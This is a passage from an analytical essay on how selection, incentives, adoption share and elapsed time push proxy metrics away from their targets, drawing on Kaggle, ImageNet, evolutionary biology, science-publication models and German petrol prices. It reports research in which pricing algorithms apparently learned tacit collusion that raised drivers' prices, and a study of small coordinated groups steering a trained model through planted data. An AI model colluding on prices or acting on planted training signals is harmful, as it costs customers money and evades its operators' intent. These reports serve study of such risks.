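In these results, problems did not grow with the number of attempts. Tens of thousands of submissions produced little divergence on Kaggle, while 27 variants caused a serious dispute on Chatbot Arena. All of these older studies define the target narrowly, as the score on another test of the same kind. They can detect luck and adaptation to particular questions, but not a gap between doing well on the test and being useful.

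The size of the test explains much of the contrast. On the 50,000 images that ImageNet researchers used for testing, a model with 75.6% accuracy has a random error of about 0.19 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally accurate, independent models would gain about 0.6 points by luck, and the best of a million would gain about 0.9. With 400 test examples, as in one of the Kaggle competitions that showed a large gap, the best of 1,000 would gain about 7 points. The random error is also small on Chatbot Arena, but many models have nearly equal ratings, so a few points can change the ranking.

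**Similar entries** further reduce the effect of luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Without accounting for this similarity, the paper calculates that researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet and still have 95% confidence that every score was within one point of the truth. Accounting for it allows about four times as many. Some of the agreement arises because certain images are hard for every model, so agreement alone doesn't show that the models copy one another. It still reduces the effect of luck, because models that succeed and fail on the same images are also lucky on the same images.

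Selective reporting matters most when the same score both selects the winner and measures its success. A Kaggle contestant can hide failed attempts, but the private score comes from examples that gave no feedback during the contest, so luck on the public examples does not raise it. On Chatbot Arena, the votes that helped a company choose a variant also counted towards its published rating. Counting only published models also underestimates N, because it leaves out the private attempts.

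Feedback can make each attempt far more effective. Mania and colleagues note that for k models chosen in advance and n test examples, the error in the scores grows roughly as √((log k)/n). If contestants use earlier scores to design later models, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n).

If a contestant who knows none of the answers to a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions submits 10,000 random answer sheets, the best one will score about 50.9%. The contestant can do better by using all 10,000 scores, reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half and then submitting the majority answer to each question. Each score carries a tiny amount of information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines it. This entry will score about 64%, though the contestant's accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

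Contestants have tried milder versions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson that adjusted its model semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely they see their scores. In the example above, rounding scores to the nearest whole percent would leave the number of submissions at 10,000, but only about 250 of the sheets would show anything other than 50%. A majority vote over those sheets would score about 57% instead of 64%.

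## Selection strength

Selection strength measures how much more likely a unit is to survive, how much faster it grows or how much more it earns for each extra point on the metric. Counting attempts doesn't capture this. If a hundred schools try a hundred lesson plans, little changes if the best-scoring plan spreads no faster than the worst.

### How selection moves an average

The standard formula comes from the geneticist George Price, who published it in 1970. Give each unit a share q of the total, a score z and a growth factor w, where w = 1.1 means 10% growth. Let w̄ be the average growth factor. After one period, the unit's share is q′ = q × w/w̄. If no unit changes its own score, the average score changes by

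Σ(q′ − q)z = Σq(w/w̄ − 1)z = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when units with higher scores tend to grow faster.

Suppose half the firms score 10 and shrink to 0.9 times their size, while the other half score 20 and grow to 1.1 times their size. The average growth factor is 1, and the covariance is ½ × (−0.1) × (−5) + ½ × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The average score therefore rises from 15 to 15.5, even though no firm has improved its score.

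The covariance is also the selection strength multiplied by the variance of the scores, two quantities that are easy to confuse. Here the selection strength is 0.02, because each extra point of score adds 2 percentage points of growth, and the variance is 25. If all units have the same score, the variance is zero, so even strong selection has no effect.

Selection on the proxy metric also changes the target, usefulness. If low-scoring firms have a usefulness of 12 and high-scoring firms 14, on the same scale as the score, average usefulness rises by 0.1 in the first period and the divergence is 0.4. With only these two kinds of firm, average usefulness always rises a fifth as much as the average score. It keeps rising even as the divergence grows, until the low-scoring firms have vanished.

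The full Price equation has a second term for changes within units. Teaching to the test counts toward this term when existing schools change their methods, and toward the selection term when schools that already teach that way attract more pupils.

### Adding up selection over time

Selection strength is a rate, so a society's position on the horizontal axis depends on how strong selection is and how long it has lasted. The table continues the example with the same growth factors.

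| Periods elapsed | Share of high scorers | Average score | Rise in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 88% | 18.8 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 98% | 19.8 | 0.03 |

Selection strength is the same in every row, but its effect shrinks as the variance declines. A market in which the high scorers' relative advantage compounds twice as fast would reach the values in the second row after five periods instead of ten. At that row, both markets have the same accumulated selection, but they reached it at different rates.

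Accumulated pressure is the sum of selection over the periods, but the result depends on which measure of selection one sums. KL divergence is a poor choice because it behaves like a squared distance, so many small steps in one direction add up to much less than the divergence between the start and the end. Over the first ten periods, the divergences between each period and the next sum to only about 0.05 bits, whereas the divergence between the starting shares and those after ten periods is 0.47 bits.

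*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. It measures accumulated selection as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with selection and the distribution the same population would have reached through mutation and chance alone. If selection fixes n positions in a DNA sequence, each with four possible letters, it has accumulated 2n bits of information, or fewer if it only makes some letters more likely. The information is high when a population that evolved again under the same conditions would reach much the same outcome.

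Biologists face the same baseline problem but are better placed to solve it. They can calculate the neutral case from a model of mutation and chance, and for some traits they can measure it directly. Experimenters have put random DNA sequences into yeast and bacteria and recorded how active the neighbouring genes became. An equivalent experiment in education would require running a school system on randomly generated teaching methods, which nobody can do.

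Hledík and colleagues also prove that the information gained in one generation cannot exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce, or twice that if selection acts on both parents.

*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to make one gene variant universal does not depend on how strong selection is. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later equated this number with the information gained. The firms example illustrates why the total does not depend on the strength of selection. In each period, the high scorers' share grows by a factor of 1.1/w̄. The product of these factors is the total growth in their share, so the logarithms of the factors add up to the logarithm of the total growth. Going from half of the market to nearly all of it nearly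 doubles the share, which is about 1 bit whether it takes 20 periods or 200.

Selection can also maintain information without accumulating more, a distinction drawn by Hledík and colleagues. This happens when mutation removes as much information as selection adds. The same could happen in a school system that rewards test practice every year but loses its most practised teachers as fast as it gains them. The sum of selection over the years would keep growing while teaching stayed the same. That sum behaves like a measure of input rather than of results, which are measured by the divergence from the neutral case.

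Strong selection today does not imply much selection in the past. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss a model in which the effect of every DNA position depends on all the others. A random genome of 5 million positions stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would make the organism less fit. Selection then protects every position, so counting protected positions would give 10 million bits, even though selection never altered the vast majority of those positions. Similarly, in an industry where every departure from standard practice loses money, the practices may owe more to accident than to competition.

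### Incentive intensity

Selection changes which units survive and grow, whereas pay can change what each unit does. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) model an employer who pays a fixed wage plus an amount b for each point of measured performance. This amount is the *incentive intensity*, the counterpart of selection strength when the reward is pay.

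Suppose a worker earns a bonus of b per point, each unit of effort adds one point, and effort e costs the worker ce²/2. The worker stops at e = b/c, where the cost of another point equals the bonus, so doubling b doubles the effort. If the worker also has a task that nobody measures, and the cost depends only on total effort across both tasks, any positive bonus on the measured task draws all the effort away from the other one.

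Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or none, can be best when an employer cannot measure an important part of the job. Teachers paid by test scores were one of their examples. In most jobs, workers care somewhat about the unmeasured tasks or get tired of doing only one thing, so a bonus shifts less of their effort to the measured tasks. How far the bonus makes the metric diverge from the goal depends on how easily workers can move effort between tasks, which cannot be inferred from the size of the bonus.

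### How strongly markets reward productivity

Economists can estimate selection strength for businesses by measuring how much faster the more productive ones add jobs. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that this link has weakened in the United States, although differences in productivity between businesses have grown. The paper's 2018 working version compares average manufacturing plants with plants whose productivity is one standard deviation above their industry's average. The table shows how many percentage points faster the more productive plants grew per year.

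| Type of plant | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, young firms | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech, mature firms | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other manufacturing, young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 |

In mature firms outside high-tech, the lead was just above 5 points in the 1980s and 1990s and fell by about half a point in the 2000s. The researchers held the standard deviation constant over time, so the changes reflect selection strength, not changes in the spread of productivity.

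Price's formula converts these figures into a rough estimate of the effect on average productivity. In high-tech manufacturing, a standard deviation of productivity was about 0.40 on a logarithmic scale. If plants start out equal in size and total employment is stable, a growth lead of 16 percentage points raises average log productivity by 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064 in a year, and a lead of 9 points raises it by 0.036. Much of this gain is temporary, because selection accumulates only to the extent that plants keep their productivity lead, and they keep only about 60% to 70% of it from one year to the next.

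Newer estimates all show that the link weakened, but explanations differ. In *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024) estimate that the response of job growth at American plants to changes in profitability fell from 0.113 in the 1980s to 0.064 in the 2000s. They attribute most of the decline to higher costs of hiring and dismissing workers, and very little to market power.

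*Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 countries and finds that employment became less responsive to productivity in most of them. The decline was statistically significant in around half, typically at 2% to 6% of the initial level per year, compared with about 4.1% for American manufacturing between 2000 and 2013. Unlike in the United States, differences in productivity shocks between firms also shrank in most of the European countries, so both parts of Price's covariance probably fell.

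Biondi and colleagues used detailed German data and reached a different explanation from Cooper's. In their account, productive firms increasingly raised their profit margins or used methods that needed less labour, and adjustment costs were an unlikely cause. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from using jobs to measure success, because a firm that turns higher productivity into profit instead of jobs has still been rewarded. However, they also found that sales moved between firms less than before, so the decline is not limited to employment.

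Productivity in these studies is partly a proxy. Biondi and colleagues note that their main measure uses revenue, so it combines technical efficiency with how much customers like the product. With that reservation, selection pressure on productivity in American manufacturing was weaker in the 2000s than in the 1980s. A horizontal axis based on computing power would have shown an increase over the same period.

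### Selection on publication counts

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated what happens when scientists' publication counts determine whose methods spread. Their community has 100 laboratories, none of which cheats or plans ahead. Each has a level of effort e between 1 and 100, which starts at 75, and the simulation proceeds as follows:

1. In each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful laboratories do fewer studies.
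2. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory detects a true one with probability W = 0.8 and mistakes a false one for true with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e).
3. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.
4. The oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods. With a probability of 1%, the new laboratory's effort differs from its parent's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

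The researchers ran the simulation 50 times for a million steps each, and selection drove effort down. Effort still eventually fell to its minimum in runs with replication studies. The model's formulas give the following values for laboratories that test only new hypotheses.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per laboratory in 100 steps | 7.8 | 68 |
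| True findings per laboratory in 100 steps | 5 | 8 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The literature becomes far less reliable, but each laboratory publishes more true findings than before, because it does more studies and its probability of detecting a true effect stays at 0.8. Whether the target falls therefore depends on whether it is defined as the reliability of the literature or the number of true findings. A reader who could easily tell true findings from false ones would be better off.

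Selection also gets stronger as methods deteriorate, even though the rules stay the same. By the same formulas, lowering effort by one unit increases a laboratory's publications by about 0.6% when effort is 75 and by nearly 7% when it is 10.

The time course is not a forecast for real science. A laboratory lasts about 100 steps on average, so a million steps is 10,000 lifetimes, or 300,000 years if each laboratory lasts 30 years. The pace depends on how much variation is built into the model, and here the whole community produces only about one change in effort per 100 steps. Smaldino and McElreath point out that the process would be faster if laboratories copied successful rivals.

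They also tested whether replication could stop the decline in effort. A failed replication took away 100 times what the original laboratory had gained from the finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

A simplified version without evolution suggests why. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average than careless ones, but the careless laboratories that escaped detection earned the most. The best of ten laboratories founds the next one, so the top of the distribution matters more than the average. A measure of selection strength based on average earnings could therefore indicate selection for careful work while the population moves towards careless work.

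Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model and found a coding error in the original, which Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged in a correction. The error affected the runs in which laboratories could also inherit a tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, replication rose to nearly 100% of studies by about step 730,000, because journals always published replications. Once effort had fallen far enough, laboratories gained more from careless new research than from replication, and replication declined. The false-positive rate still reached 0.67, but only after more than a million steps. Someone who stopped the simulation at step 700,000 would have seen replication rising and missed its later decline.

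The real-world evidence supports a weaker claim than the simulation does. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, covering social and behavioural science research from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no trend over that period. They also cite data showing that evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications at hiring in 2005 and 22 in 2013. These figures are consistent with a system that rewards output and doesn't improve its methods, but they don't show that methods got worse.

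### Keeping only the top fraction

Many institutions select by keeping everyone above a cut-off, as when a university admits the top tenth of applicants. If q is the fraction kept, a natural measure of strength is −log₂ q bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two reproduce. Keeping one in eight is 3 bits of selection. Selection on any one metric, such as running speed, can be at most 3 bits, and it is zero if accidents decide which children survive.

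As q shrinks, the outcome depends on whether the target or the error has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common in it. The one with the heavier tail accounts for most of the very high scores.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses earlier theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to distinguish three cases by how the correlation between proxy and target among the survivors changes as the cut-off rises. In the *benign* case, the target has the heavier tail and selection remains useful. In the *weak* case, the correlation shrinks to zero, so selecting harder achieves nothing more. In the *strong* case, where the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative and the survivors' average target value falls, and it can fall without limit.

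That last outcome requires large errors to occur with low target values. If error and target are independent, a higher target value always makes a unit more likely to pass the cut-off. The survivors can then lose the gains from earlier selection, but they cannot be worse on average than the original population. If cheating takes time away from teaching, error and target are no longer independent, because the schools with the most inflated scores are also those where pupils learn least.

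The theorems describe what happens as q approaches zero, which may be little help in predicting what happens at the cut-offs institutions use. Suppose the target is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is accurate for 99% of schools, but a random 1% cheat and add 10 points to their scores.

| Fraction of schools kept | Average target value of the survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 |
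| 10% | 1.62 |
| 5% | 1.72 |
| 2% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.75 |

At a 1% cut-off, the selected schools are almost exactly those that cheat, and these schools are only average on the target. Below 1%, selection works again, because all the cheating schools have the same error and their ranking depends only on the target. The case is benign by the tail criterion, since errors cannot exceed 10 while the target has no upper limit, but a ministry that moved its cut-off from 5% to 1% would still lose everything that selection had gained.

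*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and errors can grow in many directions. The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so treating the strong case as the default is a judgement about which family applies.

### Selection on a score that nobody can change

Suppose a ministry shifts school places toward older schools, so that a school's annual growth rate is 0.2 percentage points higher for each year since its founding. If the total number of places stays constant and founding dates have a standard deviation of 40 years, the average founding date, weighted by places, moves back by 0.002 × 40² = 3.2 years every year. Selection is strong and the metric, average school age, rises steadily, but teachers have no reason to work differently.

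Whether this counts as optimization pressure depends on what the axis is meant to measure. Selection strength correctly measures how the ministry is reshaping the school system, and learning may even improve if older schools happen to teach better. But it doesn't measure the pressure on people's behaviour. Incentive intensity doesn't either, because the ministry can offer any bonus it likes for an early founding date without getting anyone to put in more effort.

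In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the effect of selection depends on which traits laboratories can change and pass on. In one set of runs, laboratories could not change their effort but could change W, their chance of detecting a true hypothesis. Selection then raised both W and the false-positive rate to 1, so every study gave a positive result. If neither effort nor W could change, the luckiest of ten laboratories would still found the next laboratory, but the new one would be no more productive than any other. Average output would therefore stay the same, even though success would depend on publications as strongly as before.

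Schools may also be able to change seemingly fixed scores in ways the ministry did not expect. For example, a new school could merge with an old one and claim its founding date.

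## Adoption share

Estimating selection strength takes years of data on which firms or schools grow, whereas surveys routinely count how many people and firms use a technology. The *adoption share* is the fraction of some stated population that uses it. If each member of the population has a weight w, and a is 1 for members that use the technology and 0 for the rest, then

adoption share = Σwa / Σw.

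An adoption share always lies between 0 and 100% and is easy to compare across countries, but an analyst has to choose the population, the weights and what counts as using the technology. Several of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed for tracking human influence are adoption shares, such as AI's share of major corporate decisions.

### A share of what?

In late 2026, the adoption share in the United States was 16%, 25% or 53%, depending on the definition. About 25% of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup surveyed employees instead, and found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

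These figures are compatible. A company with 10,000 employees is one business, so it barely affects a count of businesses but can greatly affect a count of employees. Employees can also use a chatbot that their employer never bought.

Weights also matter within a single industry. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that Germany's two largest petrol brands, Aral and Shell, have just over a quarter of the country's stations but sell 41% of its fuel. If only those two brands installed pricing software, the adoption share would be about 25% by station and 41% by litre.

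None of the American figures is specific to a particular metric. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts toward the 53% but may not affect profit margins. To measure the pressure on petrol margins, an analyst would need to know what fraction of stations let software set their prices, which companies rarely disclose.

### Pricing software in German petrol stations

Assad and colleagues found a way to estimate this fraction without observing the software. German petrol stations must report price changes to a government unit within a minute, so the researchers had detailed prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. Trade publications suggested that AI pricing tools became widely available in Germany in mid-2017. The researchers looked for stations whose behaviour changed suddenly, as follows:

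1. They tracked three habits of each station: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change.
2. For each habit, they tested every week in a long window as a possible break and picked the week in which behaviour before and after differed most clearly.
3. They classified a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two habits fell within four weeks of each other.

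Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from 6 changes a day to 9, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. The method identified 3,323 adopters, or 21% of all stations, although the paper's introduction gives about 30%, presumably with a different denominator. More than half of the adopters' breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017.

Simply comparing adopters' margins with those of other stations would mislead, because adopters stood in denser areas and faced more competitors. A good manager might also both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The study therefore needed an *instrument*, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but has no other connection to its margins.

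They based the instrument on the decisions of brand headquarters, which can subsidize new technology and train staff to use it. Since they couldn't observe those decisions either, they used the fraction of a brand's other stations that had adopted. In a postcode with two stations, whose brands have fractions B₁ and B₂, the instrument is B₁B₂ for both adopting and B₁(1 − B₂) + B₂(1 − B₁) for exactly one adopting. The estimates use only the part of adoption that these quantities predict. This works if headquarters did not at the same time change anything else that affects margins, such as the brand's general pricing policy.

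The metric was the margin per litre (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price), which averaged about 8 cents. At stations with no competitor in their postcode, the average margin did not change significantly after adoption. In postcodes with two stations, the effect depended on whether both had adopted.

| Stations using the software | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Approximate 95% range |
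|---|---|---|
| One of two | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

When both stations used the software, margins were about 38% higher than in markets where neither did. When only one used it, the data show no increase, though they can't rule out a small one.

The published article, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern for markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted. The size of the rise is less certain. It was 28% in the September 2020 draft. In a 2023 summary of the forthcoming article, Clark and his co-author Ershov put it at "almost 40 percent". After publication, Ershov put it at 30% in a talk for MSI, a marketing research institute. The method also changed. By 2023 the researchers were using four signs of adoption, including how stations responded to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20%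 of stations as adopters. All three estimates of the rise fall within the 2021 version's uncertainty range of about 10% to 66%.

If stations adopted at random and the national share was p, both stations would be adopters in p² of the two-station markets. The average margin across the country would then rise smoothly with p, even if margins in each market rose only when the second station adopted. Actual adoption was slightly more clustered. About 23% of the stations in two-station postcodes adopted, so random adoption would have put two adopters in about 5% of those postcodes, but about 8% had two. If every adopter in these postcodes had faced a rival without the software, the adoption share would have been the same but, by the estimates above, margins would not have risen.

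### A year before margins rose

The estimated increase in margins was 0.6 cents per litre in the first six months after both stations adopted, and 1.2 cents in the next six. Neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. After a year the estimate was 3.9 cents, which was significant. The researchers describe this as a delay of about a year, but the estimates are also consistent with a gradual rise that began soon after adoption.

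Two markets with an adoption share of 100% can have very different margins if one has used the software for three months and the other for eighteen.

The researchers think the software learned not to compete. When both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they did not become more likely to match a price increase. The station that usually charged more had undercut its rival on about 10% of days before adoption, and it stopped doing so afterward. A station gains little from cutting its price if its rival follows within minutes, so prices can stay high without any agreement between the owners.

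Simulations of learning software don't reproduce this timing well. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that an earlier, widely cited simulation needed about a million rounds to reach stable high prices, which would take decades if stations changed prices about once an hour. His more modern algorithm can do it in about 50,000 rounds, or six years at that pace, but only 36% of his tests ended in high prices that neither side could profitably undercut. Assad and colleagues assumed that a round lasts only a few minutes and that developers may first train the software on past data, both of which would shorten the time needed.

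The higher margins are a fairly clear case of a proxy metric moving away from its target. A profit margin can indicate that a business serves its customers well. In markets with two adopters, drivers paid about 4 cents more per litre, and the study contains no evidence that they got better petrol or service in return.

Nobody outside the industry knows which stations bought which product. One software company told the researchers that it had never operated in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its product was available there. For Sweden, however, Friberg knew which algorithm each station used and when (*Pricing Algorithms*, 2025). Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average than without it. But three of the four major chains used simpler, rule-based algorithms from outside suppliers. Sweden's adoption share is therefore large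 only if it includes these simpler algorithms.

A single adopter can also have a larger effect in other markets than it did in Germany. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some of them adopted faster pricing technology. Assad and colleagues looked for this effect in Germany and found no significant change in the margins of stations whose only rival had adopted.

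### Thresholds for joining

The German study takes adoption as given and estimates its effect on margins. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, examines how adoption itself spreads when people watch one another. Its example is a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting. In an otherwise identical crowd where the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still starts but nobody joins, so participation is 1% instead of 100%.

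For a large population, let F(r) be the fraction of people whose threshold is r or less. If a fraction r has adopted in one period, the fraction in the next period is F(r), and adoption stops spreading once F(r) = r.

The table applies this to an invented population of firms deciding whether to buy some software. Each firm buys once the share of firms using the software passes its own threshold. The thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and firms with a threshold of zero or less buy even if no other firm uses the software. A price cut lowers every firm's threshold.

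| Average threshold | Final adoption share |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 24% | nearly 100% |

Lowering the average threshold from 30% to 25% adds about three percentage points to the adoption share, while lowering it one more point, to 24%, adds about 96 percentage points. The firms in the last two rows have almost the same reasons to buy, so the difference in adoption is a poor measure of how strongly each group wants what the software offers. Granovetter found that a small change in the spread of the thresholds can have the same effect. With an average threshold of 25%, increasing the standard deviation slightly beyond about 12 points raises participation from around 6% to nearly 100%.

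His basic model lets people join but gives them no reason to leave, though real users sometimes do. In an experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and fewer used it as they gained experience. The experiment also produced only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion when people could choose whether to adopt them. Simulations that give every firm an algorithm may therefore overstate the risk of collusion.

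### How a small group can steer an algorithm

In German markets with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted, but a tiny share is sometimes enough. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of users who coordinate changes to their own data to influence a platform's algorithm. Suppose a fraction α of the freelancers on a job platform add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and list the same skill. The platform trains a model on everyone's résumés to predict people's skills. The group's success is measured by how often the model predicts the chosen skill for résumés with the symbol, whoever wrote them.

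If the platform's model makes the best possible predictions from its data, the success rate is at least

1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α.

Here ξ is the fraction of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to some other skill and is at most 1. Group members and others who happen to use the symbol in effect vote on what it means, and the group wins easily if few others use it. With Δ = 1, the worst case for the group, the following shares guarantee a success rate of 90%.

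| Ordinary résumés with the symbol | Share of users that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |

The required share varies by a factor of 5,000, although the group's goal and the algorithm are the same in every row. Hardt and colleagues tested their theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times on data that included tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés. The results closely matched the theory, and very small groups could exert significant control over the model.

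The same approach could raise a social metric. For example, fans can try to get a song recommended more often by changing where it appears in their playlists. If they succeed, the song gets more plays, but the share of listeners involved may be too small for a survey to detect.

Such a group also has to be organized. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) cites later research on free-riding, where people leave the work to others because they will benefit anyway, and on how the platform's choice of algorithm affects a group's chances. When several groups act at once, the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) has the outcome depend on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree. If 2% of users try to promote a song and another 2% try to bury it, the adoption share is 4%, but the two groups may largely cancel each other out.

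### Committed minorities

A platform's algorithm learns from everyone's data at once, whereas people usually learn from those they deal with directly. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to change a social convention. They put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, participants met in pairs and each proposed a name for a person in a photograph. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Participants saw only the results of their own pairings, but every group settled on a single name.

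The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Their share ranged from about 15% to 35% across groups. Most of the group switched to the new name when confederates made up at least a quarter of the members, while almost everyone else kept the old name when the share was smaller.

The experiment could not locate the 25% threshold very precisely, because there were only ten groups and each person in a group of 20 accounts for five percentage points. The threshold also depends on how people learn, so it can differ between settings. In the researchers' model, participants choose names according to what their recent partners did, and the threshold changes with the number of past rounds they remember.

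Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with language models instead of people. The models played in pairs, chose names from a fixed list and received points when their choices matched. Each had access only to a short record of its own past encounters. The populations settled on a common name without central instruction, and some names won far more often than others even when individual models had shown no initial preference for them.

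The researchers then added agents that always used an alternative name. A large enough minority could overturn the existing convention, but the size needed varied considerably with the language model and the name the population already used. The minority could be smaller if it promoted a name the models tended to favour. So no single critical share applies to all populations of AI agents, let alone to an economy.

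Ordinary adoption figures also don't measure commitment. The confederates in these experiments never gave up the new name, whereas most people who use a technology will stop if it doesn't suit them. Replacing half of the confederates with people who were only trying out the new name would leave the initial share the same but probably weaken its effect.

### When the share tracks pressure

Adoption share works best for one technology in one industry over a short period. If every user pushes the metric equally hard and their effects add up, doubling the share doubles the pressure. Even if the effects don't add up, the share can still rank situations correctly as long as each new user adds some pressure. The German results don't meet even this weaker condition, since the first adopter in a two-station market had no detectable effect on margins.

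An adoption share counts all users equally, though they often differ in size and skill. Large firms affect more customers than small ones, but weighting by sales can correct for this if the data exist. Skill is harder to account for. One supplier of petrol pricing software says that 80% to 90% of station owners don't change its default operation, so differences in skill may matter little there. Results from a general-purpose chatbot depend much more on the user, and two firms with identical subscriptions may get very different results.

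Users also have different aims. Petrol station owners can set their software to defend market share instead of maximizing profit. An owner who does so counts as an adopter but may be pushing margins down. In the 2021 version of the German study, the highest prices charged by stations without local competitors fell by about 1.2 cents per litre after adoption, but their average prices did not change significantly.

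It also matters whether users buy from the same supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines batteries that trade in electricity markets, whose owners often leave the bidding to outside software companies. Bids moved together more closely in regions where fewer of these companies controlled more of the capacity. The study measures this concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. If every owner in a region uses one of these companies, the adoption share is 100%, but the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 when four companies have equal shares and 1 when one company serves everyone.

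Once everyone has adopted a technology, its adoption share can't rise, but the technology can still improve. If a Swedish petrol chain replaced its rule-based pricing with AI, its stations would probably change their prices much more often, as did the few stations Friberg observed making the switch, but the share of stations using a pricing algorithm would stay the same.

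## Elapsed time

Unlike an adoption share, elapsed time keeps increasing after everyone has the technology. Most charts of a social metric put years on the horizontal axis. Every test result, price and click comes with a date, so an analyst needs no baseline or company records. But elapsed time measures optimization pressure only if the pressure is the same every year, or if someone knows how it varied.

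Optimization pressure accumulates over time. If the pressure is constant, the accumulated total is proportional to the number of years elapsed. Suppose instead that a ministry pays teachers bonuses worth 1% of salary for three years and 4% for the next three, and that pressure is proportional to the bonus. The accumulated total is 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15, of which only 3 came in the first three years. If divergence grows in proportion to accumulated pressure, a plot of divergence against that total is a straight line, but a plot against years becomes four times as steep after year three.

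### When the clock starts

*Time under incentive* is the number of years since a metric began to carry consequences, which is different from calendar time. Education Week (2000) compared test results in two American states. Washington, in the third year of its testing program, reported higher scores in almost every subject. In Maryland, scores dipped for the first time in the program's seven years. Researchers had found that scores on a new test typically start low, climb fast for the first two years or so, hold steady for several more and then slowly decline. Daniel Koretz, a social scientist at the research organization RAND, called this pattern "pretty much universal". If he was right, Washington and Maryland were at different stages of the same pattern, and their results seemed to conflict only because they were compared by calendar year.

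The starting date is often unclear. Texas introduced its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in 1990, but *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) dates its full implementation to 1994. By 1998 the program was therefore either eight or four years old. The date is clearer in Chicago, which introduced an accountability policy in 1996–97. Brian Jacob's *Accountability Incentives and Behavior* reports a sharp rise in maths and reading scores afterwards.

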